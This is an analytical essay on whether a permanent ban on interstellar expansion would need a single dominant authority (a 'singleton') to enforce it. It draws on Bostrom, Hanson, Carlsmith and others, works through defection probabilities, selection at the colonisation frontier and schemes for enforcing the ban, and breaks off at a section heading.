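# Whether lasting restraint from cosmic expansion needs a singleton to enforce it

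## What a singleton is and why one defector matters

Nearly all the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilisation could ever reach lies outside the Solar System, and nobody owns it. Writers on the far future sometimes call these resources the cosmic commons. Most of them discuss how best to divide or use the commons, and fewer discuss leaving it alone. Some people think that settlement on such a scale would multiply suffering or the risk of catastrophe, and others fear that a race for territory would waste much of what was there to gain. Suppose most of the powers able to reach other stars shared these worries and agreed to stay at home. What would stop a power that refused, or one that agreed and later changed its mind?

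One view is that only a single authority with the power to police all others could permanently prevent cosmic expansion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an order with such an authority a singleton. The idea that lasting restraint needs one draws on his work, although he was more concerned with how to expand well than with whether to expand. People use both "restraint" and "singleton" in more than one sense, and the strength of this view depends on which senses are meant.

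### Staying, waiting, and expanding by rule

Non-expansion is a lasting policy of not settling or seizing resources beyond an agreed limit. The limit might be the edge of the Solar System or a handful of nearby stars, but it must not change over time. Defection means expanding past the limit while others keep to it.

Few writers defend non-expansion as a permanent policy. Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, considers it as a protection against disasters that could spread across a whole galaxy, but dismisses it as "not a serious option" because it would forgo most of the good that space resources could do. Advocates of caution usually want delay. *The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues against taking a step now if it is effectively irreversible, carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, has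 no reliable safeguard at present, and could wait without losing comparable benefits. If the last condition holds because settlement can still happen later, the argument supports waiting, and the book accordingly concludes that humanity should hold off "unless and until" it can show that robust safeguards exist.

Proposals for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, have the same structure. The economist Robin Hanson, who opposes the idea, reports in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) that Toby Ord proposed a period of centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years.

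Other proposals, including Bostrom's, would let expansion go ahead under rules. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), every interstellar probe would have to carry a superintelligent enforcer with a narrow remit, and launches might wait until people had settled the enforcer's rules. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists avoiding a colonisation race that would consume the cosmic commons as one advantage of a singleton. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) suggests that a singleton could postpone wide-ranging colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable.

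An argument that works for one of these policies may fail for another. If settlement is allowed, an enforcer can travel with the settlers and gain resources as they do. Under a delay, each party gives up time but can expect its share later. Under non-expansion, the forbidden resources stay unclaimed for as long as the policy lasts, so the temptation to take them never expires, and any enforcer has to guard a frontier without occupying what lies beyond it.

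### Bostrom's definition and its two readings

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with only one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. That control would include a ban on settling other stars. An agency's domain depends on who is within reach. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to challenge it. Two supreme authorities could both be singletons if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

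Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Less obviously, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with the cultures that hold them, as a single agency. A self-enforcing moral code could also be a singleton. Its followers would favour one another, and once there were enough of them, and they could monitor compliance well enough, outsiders would do better by joining than by staying out. A singleton of any type could leave its inhabitants a good deal of freedom. LessWrong's *Singleton* says that diverse forms of organisation could exist inside one, within strict limits.

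The singleton hypothesis is Bostrom's claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom treats it as an open question but thinks it "more likely true than not", chiefly because human organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and artificial intelligence might help a singleton to form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder some kinds. The hypothesis is a forecast, logically separate from the claim that restraint needs a singleton. A singleton could form and then settle every galaxy in reach. Someone who doubts that a singleton will ever form could still think restraint impossible without one, and should then be pessimistic about restraint.

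If "singleton" covers all of these examples, the statement "only a singleton can keep restraint" is close to true by definition. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and keeping a thousand powers from expanding for a million years is such a problem. If those powers managed it through a treaty that they monitored and enforced among themselves, they would be a singleton in his broad sense. The 2004 paper confirms this reading, since Bostrom there counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and even a widely diffused moral code that provides for its own enforcement. Under the definition in the EA Forum entry on the term, humanity need only behave "roughly like a coherent agent". A critic therefore could not use independent powers keeping a durable pact as a counterexample, because those powers would count as a singleton.

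The claim is only *close* to true by definition, because some cases still seem to fall outside it. Rival powers with quite different values might each stay at home because travel takes too many resources, or because each fears what the others would do, without any common agency among them. It is unclear whether Bostrom would count such mutual fear as a singleton. For him, a moral code counts only if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across a whole society, and a single prohibition might fall short of that. The broad concept suits Bostrom's purpose, which was to distinguish species that can coordinate from species that cannot. But it is too broad for deciding who should police expansion, because it covers both a pact among equals and a permanent ruler, which carry very different dangers.

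From here on, "singleton" is used in a narrow sense to mean one dominant agent or coalition that can stop any defector without help. An order of several independent powers with no authority above them is multipolar, even if they share a code and enforce it well. Under these definitions, the claim that restraint needs a singleton could turn out to be false. Stone describes a version of each order when discussing a cap on the resources any civilisation may own. In one, a single enforcer is the only actor with legal access to enough resources to eliminate an over-expanding civilisation. In the other, the civilisations hold to a strong norm, and several of them combine against any that breaks it. Some coalitions are borderline cases, and a reasonable test is whether the coalition decides as one body and can overrule its own members. If each member decides each time whether to take part in enforcement,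 the order is still multipolar.

### The arithmetic of a single defector

Most agreements survive some cheating. If one fleet breaks a fishing quota, the quota still protects most of the fish. Interstellar settlement is different because probes can build more probes, and colonies can found more colonies, without further help from home. One launch might be enough to fill a galaxy even if every other power kept its promise. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, makes the same point about disasters that spread between stars, where "it only takes one" actor to start them. Selection makes the problem worse because, as Bostrom argues, powers that put growth first would tend to outgrow those that did not.

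Suppose there are N independent actors, and each has a probability p of defecting in any given period. The chance that one actor holds to the agreement for one period is 1 − p. For nobody to defect over T periods, every actor has to hold in every period, which makes NT separate occasions, so the chance of unbroken restraint is

(1 − p)^(NT).

When p is small, this is very nearly e^(−pNT), so only the product pNT matters. With 1,000 actors, a one-in-a-million chance of defection per actor per century, and 10,000 centuries, the product is 10, and the chance that none defects is about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. Yet any one of these actors alone would have a 99% chance of keeping its word for the entire million years.

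The chance of unbroken restraint at that same rate of defection, for various numbers of actors and lengths of time, is as follows.

| Independent actors | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

Multiplying the number of actors by ten lowers the chance of success exactly as much as multiplying the number of years by ten. Delay is also far easier to achieve than permanent restraint. A pause of ten centuries among 1,000 such actors would succeed 99% of the time, but MacAskill's million-year reflection falls in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where restraint almost certainly fails. For restraint to succeed 99% of the time there, each actor's chance of defecting would have to fall to one in a billion per century.

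In a comment on Stone's 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord ran a similar calculation for disasters that no one can defend against. If each settled planet has a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying civilisation on all planets, a million planets bring the risk to about 63% per century. Forethought likewise argues that across billions of galaxies, even a very low chance per star system makes it a "statistical inevitability" that some system goes badly wrong.

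Ord describes his parameters as arbitrary, and nobody can measure how often a technologically mature power would break a promise about space. It is also unclear what N should count. Ord is inclined to count independently governed units rather than individuals, because he thinks a well-run star system is less fragile than its most reckless citizen. Non-expansion would keep N low, because humanity would never settle the hundreds of millions of separate star systems that worry Stone. But N has to include everyone who could launch a self-copying probe, and Stone thinks humanity could quite easily mount an operation to colonise the whole reachable universe. If so, N may include firms and private groups as well as states.

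A power might break a ban on expansion because it sincerely believes that doing so would benefit everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when each of several agents can take a step alone, and each acts on its own judgement of the common good, someone takes the step more often than is best for all. This happens because judgements vary, and the agent that most overrates the benefits goes ahead.

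The 0.005% figure rests on three assumptions, and the weakest is probably that the actors decide independently. If all 1,000 actors had the same values and faced the same reasons, they would all hold back or all defect, so the chance that none would defect over a million years would be 99%, the same as for a single actor. Stone grants that moral convergence may be one of the strongest reasons to worry less. If there is a 50% chance that mature powers would all come to reject expansion for good, then the chance of lasting restraint is about 50%, even if the formula puts it near zero without convergence.

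Hopes of this kind face a well-known objection from the debate over why no aliens have visited Earth. The astrophysicist Michael Hart rejected explanations on which aliens prefer to stay at home, because the preference would have to hold for every species at every stage of its history. Wright and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, call this assumption of uniformity the "monocultural fallacy". The objection is strong for species that evolved separately and never met, but weaker for powers that share an origin, talk to one another and have signed the same agreement, though their shared origin may matter less after a million years.

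The formula also holds p constant. Restraint could have a good chance of lasting for ever if p fell quickly enough from century to century, but it would end sooner if p rose as launches became cheaper.

Finally, the formula counts restraint as having failed at the first defection. That is fair for a disaster that spreads at the speed of light, but somebody might catch a colony ship. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a colonisation race in which selection decides how settlers at the frontier behave. In an email exchange that year, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson explained that colonists in such a race already travel as fast as possible, so the resources needed to catch any who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Stone is more hopeful about catching early, slow missions, which later and faster ships could probably overtake.

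If enforcers caught 99 of every 100 defectors before they spread, the effective defection rate in the worked example would fall a hundredfold, and the chance of a million years of restraint would rise from 0.005% to about 90%. The increase would be the same whether the enforcer was a singleton or a group of neighbours acting together.

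## The case that only a singleton can keep expansion in check

The main argument for a singleton is evolutionary, since the arithmetic of defection gives no reason to prefer one to a group of neighbours. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argues that competition among independent powers gradually lets the fastest-growing ones dominate. A power that holds back to protect something it values loses ground until it gives up or no longer has any influence. If that is right, better detection would not be enough to save a treaty among equals, because the members that spent resources on enforcement would fall behind those that left it to others.

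### Bostrom's argument from selection

Bostrom wrote against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution, having produced minds and civilisation, will go on producing good things. He describes two futures in which it does not. In one, people run as software ("uploads") and buy in specialised modules for arithmetic, for language and eventually for their own decisions, because a mind that does everything for itself is as inefficient as someone who knits their own cardigans. The result is a rich economy with nobody conscious in it. In the other, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except drudgery, since any hour spent on music or friendship is an hour that a rival spends working. Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their pastimes "eudaemonic", and asks what could protect them if evolution ran against them. His argument goes roughly like this:

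1. Types of agent that are better at growing come to hold a larger and larger share of all resources.
2. Nobody can keep such types from arising without freezing society.
3. The remaining remedy is to change what success depends on, so that the types worth having are also the types that spread. This takes coordination.
4. A power that does this only within its own borders falls behind powers that do not.
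5. An order with no external competitors cannot fall behind anyone.

So if the default course of evolution is bad, only a singleton can change it.

Bostrom defends the claim that fitter types spread, even though people in rich countries today have fewer children than they could support. He argues that human preferences have not yet adjusted to modern conditions, and that slow human reproduction makes the effect hard to see. Uploads could copy themselves immediately, and their numbers might double in days. The eudaemonic agents might lose the competition without shrinking in number, as their share of the total fell towards zero. Strict property rights might keep them alive, but would not stop faster growers from reaching unowned resources first.

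Error-correcting codes could make accidental mutation negligible, but this wouldn't be enough to prevent fast-growing types from arising, because new types would also come from learning, enhancement and untried combinations of modules. Some people alive today would copy themselves freely if they could. To close off all these sources, a society would have to ban experiment and reorganisation altogether, and Bostrom considers such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself.

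The remaining option is to change what success depends on. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that kept their functions. It could leave most other agents alone, since only those that crowd out the eudaemonic ones are a threat. Bostrom doubts that a free market would be enough on its own. Thieves or captured governments might take eudaemonic agents' property, and the agents themselves might change their values over very long periods. The survival of a eudaemonic population is also a public good, so each agent would prefer that others pay for it.

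Suppose one power among many adopts the tax. Its economy produces less than it could, and its untaxed neighbours grow faster. Selection, in Bostrom's words, "would simply reemerge at a higher level", among powers instead of individuals. The taxing power becomes marginal or repeals the tax, and may do so early if it foresees falling behind. A singleton has no neighbours that could outgrow it, so its policy would not be selected against in this way.

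The argument is strong as a conditional, but Bostrom does not assert its condition, that the default course is bad. He says there is no strong reason either for or against thinking so. The conclusion also depends on his broad sense of "singleton", which here includes the winning coalition of a war between shifting alliances, if its members have bound themselves to it permanently, perhaps by letting others inspect and control their motives. The argument about borders shows that a power acting alone would lose out by restraining itself. The case for a singleton in the narrow sense needs the further premise that no league of independent members could tax or punish growth reliably enough, and Bostrom does not argue for that separately.

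The best-known popular version of the argument is Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which uses the name of a god of child sacrifice for competition that nobody controls. Alexander concludes that the only way to stop competition from eroding human values is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". In *When 'yang' goes wrong* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies this Gardener with Bostrom's singleton and notes that Alexander also warned that perfect central coordination risks "Stalin".

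### From controlled expansion to none

Bostrom wants orderly settlement, perhaps by colonists designed to want to obey the singleton's basic laws. In his view, an empty galaxy is about as great a loss as one full of mindless outsourcers. His argument therefore has to be adapted to defend non-expansion, which means rechecking its premises with "powers that stay within the limit" in place of "eudaemonic agents".

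The premise about fitness is more secure when applied to expansion. Bostrom had to leave open whether consciousness and leisure would be a handicap, but declining to take resources is a handicap almost by definition if power depends on resources. The remedy is harder, because Bostrom's singleton can tolerate a great many non-eudaemonic agents and correct its course later, while a non-expansion regime cannot tolerate even one successful settler. A tax changes incentives inside a jurisdiction, but the reward for defecting lies outside it and is far larger than anything the regime owns. Discouraging launches would therefore not be enough, and the regime would have to prevent or catch them. If anyone got away, it would also have an external competitor.

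Hanson (2003) applied the selection argument directly to non-expansion in a mailing-list exchange. Robert Bradbury had proposed that advanced life naturally comes to prefer hiding to spreading. Hanson replied that "short of a unified control over the universe" nobody can take over from evolution in the long run, so the preferences that last will be those that lead to the most progeny. Hanson's earlier essay *The Great Filter* describes the same process among colonists, where those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate end up outnumbered.

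Several astronomers thought that selection would run the other way. Hanson's 1998 paper quotes Michael Papagiannis, who argued that the distances between stars limit growth, and that only civilisations which exchange material goals for non-material ones survive those limits. Carl Sagan and William Newman held that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons before they can settle much of the Galaxy. If so, the survivors would already be peaceful and would not need a singleton to restrain them. But Hart's objection about uniformity applies here too, since Sagan and Newman say that the peaceful adaptation must apply "with very high precision, to every state and every individual". The loss of warlike civilisations could also leave peaceful ones that want to grow. Sagan and Newman expected the survivors to settle other stars, but without conquest.

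A small advantage in growth is enough to matter over the periods that non-expansion has to last. Suppose restrained powers hold 99% of all resources and one expansionist power holds 1%, and that the expansionist grows faster by 0.1 percentage points a year. The expansionist starts with one ninety-ninth of what the others have, and the ratio rises by a factor of e^(0.001t) over t years. The two sides are equal when

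e^(0.001t) = 99, so t = ln 99 / 0.001 ≈ 4,600 years.

After another 4,600 years the expansionist holds 99%. The time to parity for other starting shares and growth gaps is as follows.

| Expansionist's starting share | Gap of 0.1 points a year | Gap of 0.01 points | Gap of 0.001 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4,600 years | 46,000 years | 460,000 years |
| One in a million | 13,800 years | 138,000 years | 1.4 million years |
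| One in a billion | 20,700 years | 207,000 years | 2.1 million years |

The other powers gain little protection if an expansionist starts small. One that begins with a ten-thousandth of the original 1% needs only three times as long to reach parity. Taxing away nine tenths of its growth advantage delays parity more, but only from 4,600 years to 46,000. To keep the original 1% rival below parity for a million years, the restrained powers would have to hold the gap in growth rates under 0.0005 percentage points a year, which in practice means eliminating it.

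Assuming a constant gap overstates the expansionist's advantage in the long run and understates it early on. Bostrom points out in a footnote that even colonisation at the speed of light adds resources only polynomially. After t years, a sphere whose edge moves at a steady speed grows in volume by a fraction 3/t a year, which is 0.1% in year 3,000 and 0.01% in year 30,000, so the expansionist's growth rate must eventually fall. Early on, however, a defector could gain a great deal from a single star. If the agreed limit is the edge of the Solar System, everyone who keeps to it shares the output of the Sun, and a defector that brought one more star like it into full use would match all of them combined. The nearest such star is about 4.4 light-years away, or 44 years at a tenth of the speed of light, though harnessing its output would take much longer than getting there.

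### What selection does at a frontier

Hanson built the model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* partly to explain why astronomers see no aliens. It begins with a wave of colonisation already under way. "Seeds" fly between "oases", which are stars or other places with usable resources. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which later launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in what they want or can come to differ, that each colony decides for itself, and that an empty oasis belongs to whoever lands first. He also assumes that the wave has been travelling long enough for selection to have taken effect among the colonists. The model also holds technology fixed, which is plausible for a civilisation old enough to have explored most of what physics allows.

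Near the front of the wave, where almost every oasis is still empty, the number of new colonies that one colony founds is

G = R / (C × A).

R is the resources the colony has accumulated by launch, minus the fixed amount needed for the launching equipment. C is the resources needed for each seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to arrive. Waiting longer raises R, and therefore G, but delays the launch.

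Hanson shows that G must equal 1 at the very front. If colonies there regularly founded more than one successor each, some could give up a little of that growth to leave earlier or fly farther, and their descendants would pull ahead. This would continue until there was no growth left to give up. The front therefore moves at the highest speed at which colonies can still replace themselves.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that stars are 10 light-years apart, that seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, so each flight takes a century, and that one seed in 500 survives. Patient colonies wait 100 years, then launch 1,000 seeds and found two new colonies each. Hasty ones wait 50 years, then launch 500 seeds and found one each. The patient lineage doubles every generation but takes 200 years to advance 10 light-years, while the hasty one takes 150. After 3,000 years the hasty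 colonists are 200 light-years out and the patient ones 150, and the patient colonists find the best stars ahead of them already taken.

This outcome does not depend on what the first colonists wanted. Those who would rather stay at their star can do so, but they fall behind the front, and the colonists at the front take the next stars. The competition is also very wasteful. If the danger per light-year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far, so colonists put enormous resources into making seeds tougher. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, since even an unrestrained race leaves some resources unclaimed because they are too slow to be worth using. Colonists who fall behind hurry after the wave instead of building anything that lasts, and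 an occasional untouched star survives in a large quiet region.

Hanson finds that colonists selected for speed do not launch in earnest until growth at home begins to slow, because until then their capital multiplies faster there. He infers that such colonists would not leave our Solar System until economic growth, which has long been accelerating, began to slow. For anyone monitoring a ban, a thousand years without a launch would therefore be weak evidence that everyone had accepted restraint, since even the most ambitious expansionists would have stayed at home.

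The selection effect in Hanson's model depends on a few of its assumptions. If someone could enforce claims to empty stars, colonists would gain nothing by landing first. Hanson thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, but leaves property rights and other coordination among colonies for later research. If colonies copied their founders' values perfectly, the fastest type could take over only if some founder already belonged to it. Selection also has more effect over more generations, and crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 of them. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, contrasts this with long-range colonisation, in which probes fly so far that there are few generations and internal competition may lead to different strategies.

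The model includes nobody who stays at home, so it cannot show that somebody will eventually launch. It does show how a small breach could grow. A group of defectors might sincerely intend to take one star and stop. Most of their descendants might stop too, but the few who kept expanding would then make up the frontier. This is a reason not to tolerate modest, well-meant violations, provided that the colonies are independent and their values can change.

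This does not show that a single ruler must enforce restraint. In a later account of the frontier, Hanson (2008) says that the mix of rapacious and sustainable types will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a "crucial era". Strong coordination is a weaker requirement than a singleton in the narrow sense, unless only a singleton could achieve it on that scale.

### Races that everyone regrets, and locusts

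Hanson's wildfire can be bad in two ways, which call for different remedies. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith complains that *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate them well enough. The first is the negative-sum race, which leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. For example, two powers might each build a huge arsenal because the other is building one, or each burn whole star systems to reach the next ones sooner, though both would prefer to go slower. The remedy is to coordinate through credible, stable commitments. Carlsmith admits that this is difficult in practice but is optimistic, because better technology may make commitments easier and because nobody wants the waste.

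The other trouble comes from what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, which prize rapid growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Suppose that burning a galaxy as fast as possible let a power reach the next one 1% faster. A power that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would be appalled at the waste, and would gladly agree with its rivals that nobody should do it. A locust wants to burn the galaxy anyway, so no offer would change its mind. Others can only keep locusts from coming into existence or from growing, and Carlsmith mentions enforced limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technology and military power as ways to do so. He finds all of these frightening, but still thinks that the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

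Carlsmith concedes that locusts are "a little cheat-sy" as an example. If one may pick an opponent from the space of all possible values, it is not surprising that some opponent has an edge. The size of that edge also depends on physics, especially on whether holding a star takes far fewer resources than conquering one. His better argument is that competition could produce locusts by degrees, even if nobody started as one, because an agent that comes to value growth in itself may do slightly better than one that values growth as a means. Hanson's frontier is the sort of place where that would happen. This selection pressure is probably weaker among powers that have never left home, which suggests that locusts are more a consequence of failed restraint than a likely cause of the first failure.

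A ban on expansion, however, is hard to negotiate even between powers far less extreme than locusts. Two powers that both want as many paperclips as possible would prefer an orderly division of the galaxies to a wasteful race, and might well agree on one, but neither would prefer leaving the galaxies empty. The same is true of two powers that want as many happy lives as possible. Such powers can agree to avoid waste much more easily than they can agree to stop expanding. Among parties that can always use more resources, a permanent ban offers no mutual gain unless expansion itself endangers them all, as it would if colonies were likely to start disasters that spread between stars. Powers that stay in one star system also can't persuade the others to stop by offering them resources, because a star system has far less to offer than a galaxy.

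Powers that are easily satisfied make much better treaty partners. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith observes that an agent whose marginal utility from resources falls quickly has much less to gain from a struggle for power. If one star gave a power 99% of what it wanted, it would have little reason to break a treaty for the last 1%. A pact among such powers could be stable without an enforcer able to hold off aggressive expanders. But Bostrom's problem still applies, because selection will favor a less contented power over them if one appears.

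### Can the restrained copy their rivals?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) formulated a standard reply to the claim that good values lose, as it applies to artificial intelligence. For any strategy that an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Christiano offered this as an assumption for the sake of other arguments and did not claim that it always holds. Applied to space, it means that a power that values music and a power that values paperclips can behave identically for as long as the race lasts, and differ only in how they use the resources they gain.

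Bostrom's premise about local powers has a serious problem. His eudaemonic power falls behind because it spends on good living what its rivals invest in growth, but a patient power could invest as well and spend later. Waiting makes sense because the race will end once the expansion of the universe has carried the remaining galaxies permanently out of reach. Good values need not slow the probes much, either. A probe already needs vast amounts of navigational and technical data, and an instruction to use the resources well later would add very little. Even if good values made a power's expansion 1% slower, the sphere it filled in a given time would be only about 3% smaller in volume (0.99³ ≈ 0.97), although it would lose more if a faster rival got ahead and cut it off.

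In his talk, Carlsmith lists cases in which copying might still fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or exploit, may have frail biological humans to protect, or may devote more resources than their rivals to keeping their values stable. Recklessness could also be an advantage. A commenter on the talk adds that a race to launch probes would disadvantage those who wanted time to reflect. The size of these disadvantages for eudaemonic powers is uncertain, and some might be small.

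Whether restrained powers can respond to an expansionist by expanding too depends on why they are restrained. A power that joined a treaty because it feared a wasteful race can enter the race if the treaty collapses, and will be behind only by the defector's head start. A power that wanted a long period of reflection can launch first and reflect later, but it risks spreading values it would have rejected after reflecting. A power that opposes settlement because it expects settlement to cause suffering could take territory to keep crueller powers from settling it, and might still prevent some of that suffering.

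A power that values non-expansion in itself has no such option. If it copies the expansionist, it takes the stars it wanted to leave untouched. Postponing its goal until after the race does not help, because those stars would no longer be untouched. It might withdraw after winning, but it would be leaving systems it had already mined to build probes, and any surviving rival could move in. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that even if a power can capture as much flexible influence as its rivals, it is a further assumption that the universe and the power's values allow that influence to be turned into a good outcome. That further assumption is false for strict non-expansion.

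The selection argument therefore applies better to non-expansion than to controlled expansion, the case Bostrom designed it for. Strict abstainers would lose to the first determined rival that nobody stopped, even in a multipolar race where patient music lovers might stay competitive. Dai thought that if strategy-stealing does not work, it would make more sense either to gain enough of an advantage to take over the world and keep dangerous rivals from arising, or to get the world's governments to coordinate on preventing them. Strict abstainers face much the same choice, and they have reason to make it early, because their share of the power needed for either option is greatest before expansion begins.

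## How a single authority would police expansion

Even if the abstainers acted in time and a single authority gained the power to enforce restraint, it would have to detect and stop anyone preparing to leave for as long as the policy lasted. Writers on the far future have described four fairly concrete ways to police expansion. In one, a world government keeps everyone at home. In the other three, settlement goes ahead, and the authority relies on colonists who want to obey it, on a guard aboard every ship, or on having more resources than anyone it might have to fight.

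### A ban enforced from home

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will be strongly tempted to forbid interstellar settlement, though he does not recommend it. He reasons from a long trend in which forager bands enforced norms among their own members, farming societies did so over larger groups, and governments now enforce many global norms through local laws. If the trend continues, a strong world government is likely within a few centuries. Hanson adds that people seldom want less government even where it keeps failing, as in the war on drugs.

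Such a government would have a lot to manage. Hanson mentions capitalist competition between nations, overpopulation, and worries like Bostrom's that evolution might remove consciousness from future agents or carry their values far from ours. Hanson also expects artificial life to dominate within a few centuries and to evolve much faster than biological life, which would make these problems more pressing at about the time the government became strong enough to act on them. From there the argument goes as follows:

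1. Independent colonies could drop the government's rules. Their populations might explode, their values might drift, and their industries might outcompete those at home.
2. The government would therefore want either to control colonies tightly or to forbid them. Its leaders would also have a selfish motive, since independent colonies would lower their status.
3. Tight control is very hard at interstellar distances. Colonists cannot wait years for approval of each decision, and they cannot take part in central government as equals without slowing it down enormously.
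4. One sustained failure, in which some group breaks away and keeps expanding, can undo all the successes elsewhere. This becomes more likely as colonies multiply and spread and as technology advances.
5. A government that values its rules highly will therefore be tempted to ban settlement beyond "some manageable limits".

Hanson does not say how wide the limits would be, but they might be narrow. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune and 4.4 years to reach the nearest star system, which is more than 17 times Kohler's figure.

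The essay gives no procedure for enforcing the ban, but its argument implies one. The government would have to monitor every facility that could build and launch a self-copying probe, and act before the launch. This would be easier because everyone it policed would be close by, and it would already be supervising industry and reproduction for other reasons. But it would have nobody already stationed beyond the limit to stop a ship that got away. An escape would undo the ban only if it led to "sustained" expansion, which would not happen if the crew died on arrival or if pursuers destroyed the colony before it launched ships of its own.

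A commenter on the essay doubted that any government could enforce such a ban. The commenter wrote that people still escape from North Korea, which has the strictest emigration limits of any country, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce escapes to zero forever. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a refugee can leave on foot while an interstellar probe takes a large industrial project. That difference would shrink if technology made probes small and cheap.

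The most doubtful part of the prediction is its assumption that the government has so much to protect. In Hanson's account, the ban is a by-product of other policies. A world government that existed only to prevent war would lose little if colonies set their own population policy, and would have much less reason to keep people at home. Even under a government with broader aims, support for the ban might fade when support for those other policies did.

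Hanson also conjectures that an alien government already polices expansion. If aliens are behind some UFO sightings, which he considers plausible but far from certain, they are probably many millions of years ahead of us and yet have not filled the Galaxy. He infers that they formed a strong and lasting government to stop any of their number from becoming "grabby", his word for civilisations that expand aggressively, and that they are here to enforce the same rule on us. If this were true, it would be the only known case of non-expansion lasting for millions of years. But it cannot count as evidence that bans last, because Hanson infers the lasting government from the aliens' supposed failure to expand. The restraint would also be incomplete, since the government would have prevented settlement of other stars but still sent its agents as far as Earth.

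### Colonists who want to obey

Hanson's third step assumes that distant colonists will want things their government does not. A footnote in Bostrom's paper on human evolution describes a way to prevent this. Bostrom writes that enforcing a singleton's laws across cosmic distances for millions of years, without the singleton disintegrating, seems to be "at root a technical problem". The singleton would give every colonist it sent out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require colonists to make sure that their progeny shared the desire. Another would require them to verify more thoroughly, as technology improved, that each descendant or probe wanted to obey.

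Under this scheme, each parent monitors its own reproduction, so there is no need for a police force or messages to a distant capital. This suits machines and people running as software, whose goals an engineer might one day inspect directly, much better than it suits biological humans.

Bostrom says that rising standards would make the probability of defection approach zero. That is not quite enough, because the number of chances to defect keeps growing. Let K_n be the number of colonies founded in generation n, and q_n the chance that the founders of any one of them lack the desire to obey. The expected number of failures is

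K_1 q_1 + K_2 q_2 + K_3 q_3 + …

and for the scheme to work, the total has to stay well below one. Settlers who spread outward in a sphere found new colonies roughly in proportion to its surface, so take K_n = n². After 10,000 generations, about enough to cross the Galaxy in hops of 10 light-years, this gives some 330 billion colonies, which is close to the number of stars in the Galaxy. The result depends heavily on how fast verification improves.

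| Chance of failure at each founding | Expected failures after 10,000 generations |
| --- | --- |
| Stays at one in a million | 330,000 |
| One in a million, divided by n | 50 |
| One in a million, divided by n² | 0.01 |

In the middle row, the scheme still fails about 50 times even though the chance of failure approaches zero. Verification has to improve roughly as fast as the frontier grows. Technology presumably cannot improve forever, so most of the improvement would have to come before anybody left. This is a good reason to postpone wide settlement, as Bostrom suggests.

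The calculation counts only failures at the founding of a colony, but colonists may also change later, through learning and enhancement. Bostrom's scheme needs to preserve only one desire through these changes, which is easier than preventing them all. Another footnote in the same paper describes "safety pacts" that might help. Before altering yourself, you would give agents you trust the power to reverse the change if they concluded that your earlier self would not have approved. A software mind could appoint a copy of itself as overseer and give it a fixed period to undo the change. Bostrom proposes these pacts for individuals who want to protect their own values, but a basic law could make them compulsory.

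Colonists who had lost the desire to obey would have no reason to pass it on to their children, so the failure would persist across generations. They might also grow faster than their neighbours by skipping the verification. The basic laws could require obedient colonies to intervene, but Bostrom does not describe any force kept ready to do so.

Bostrom's scheme is hard to adapt to non-expansion. The basic law could say "do not settle beyond the limit", but his singleton checks only the colonists it sends out, and under a ban it would send out none. It would have to instil the desire to obey this law in everyone able to launch a probe, including people already alive whom nobody designed. That would be far more intrusive than checking departing colonists, unless launching took machines so advanced that the authority could check the machines instead of the people.

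### A guard on every probe

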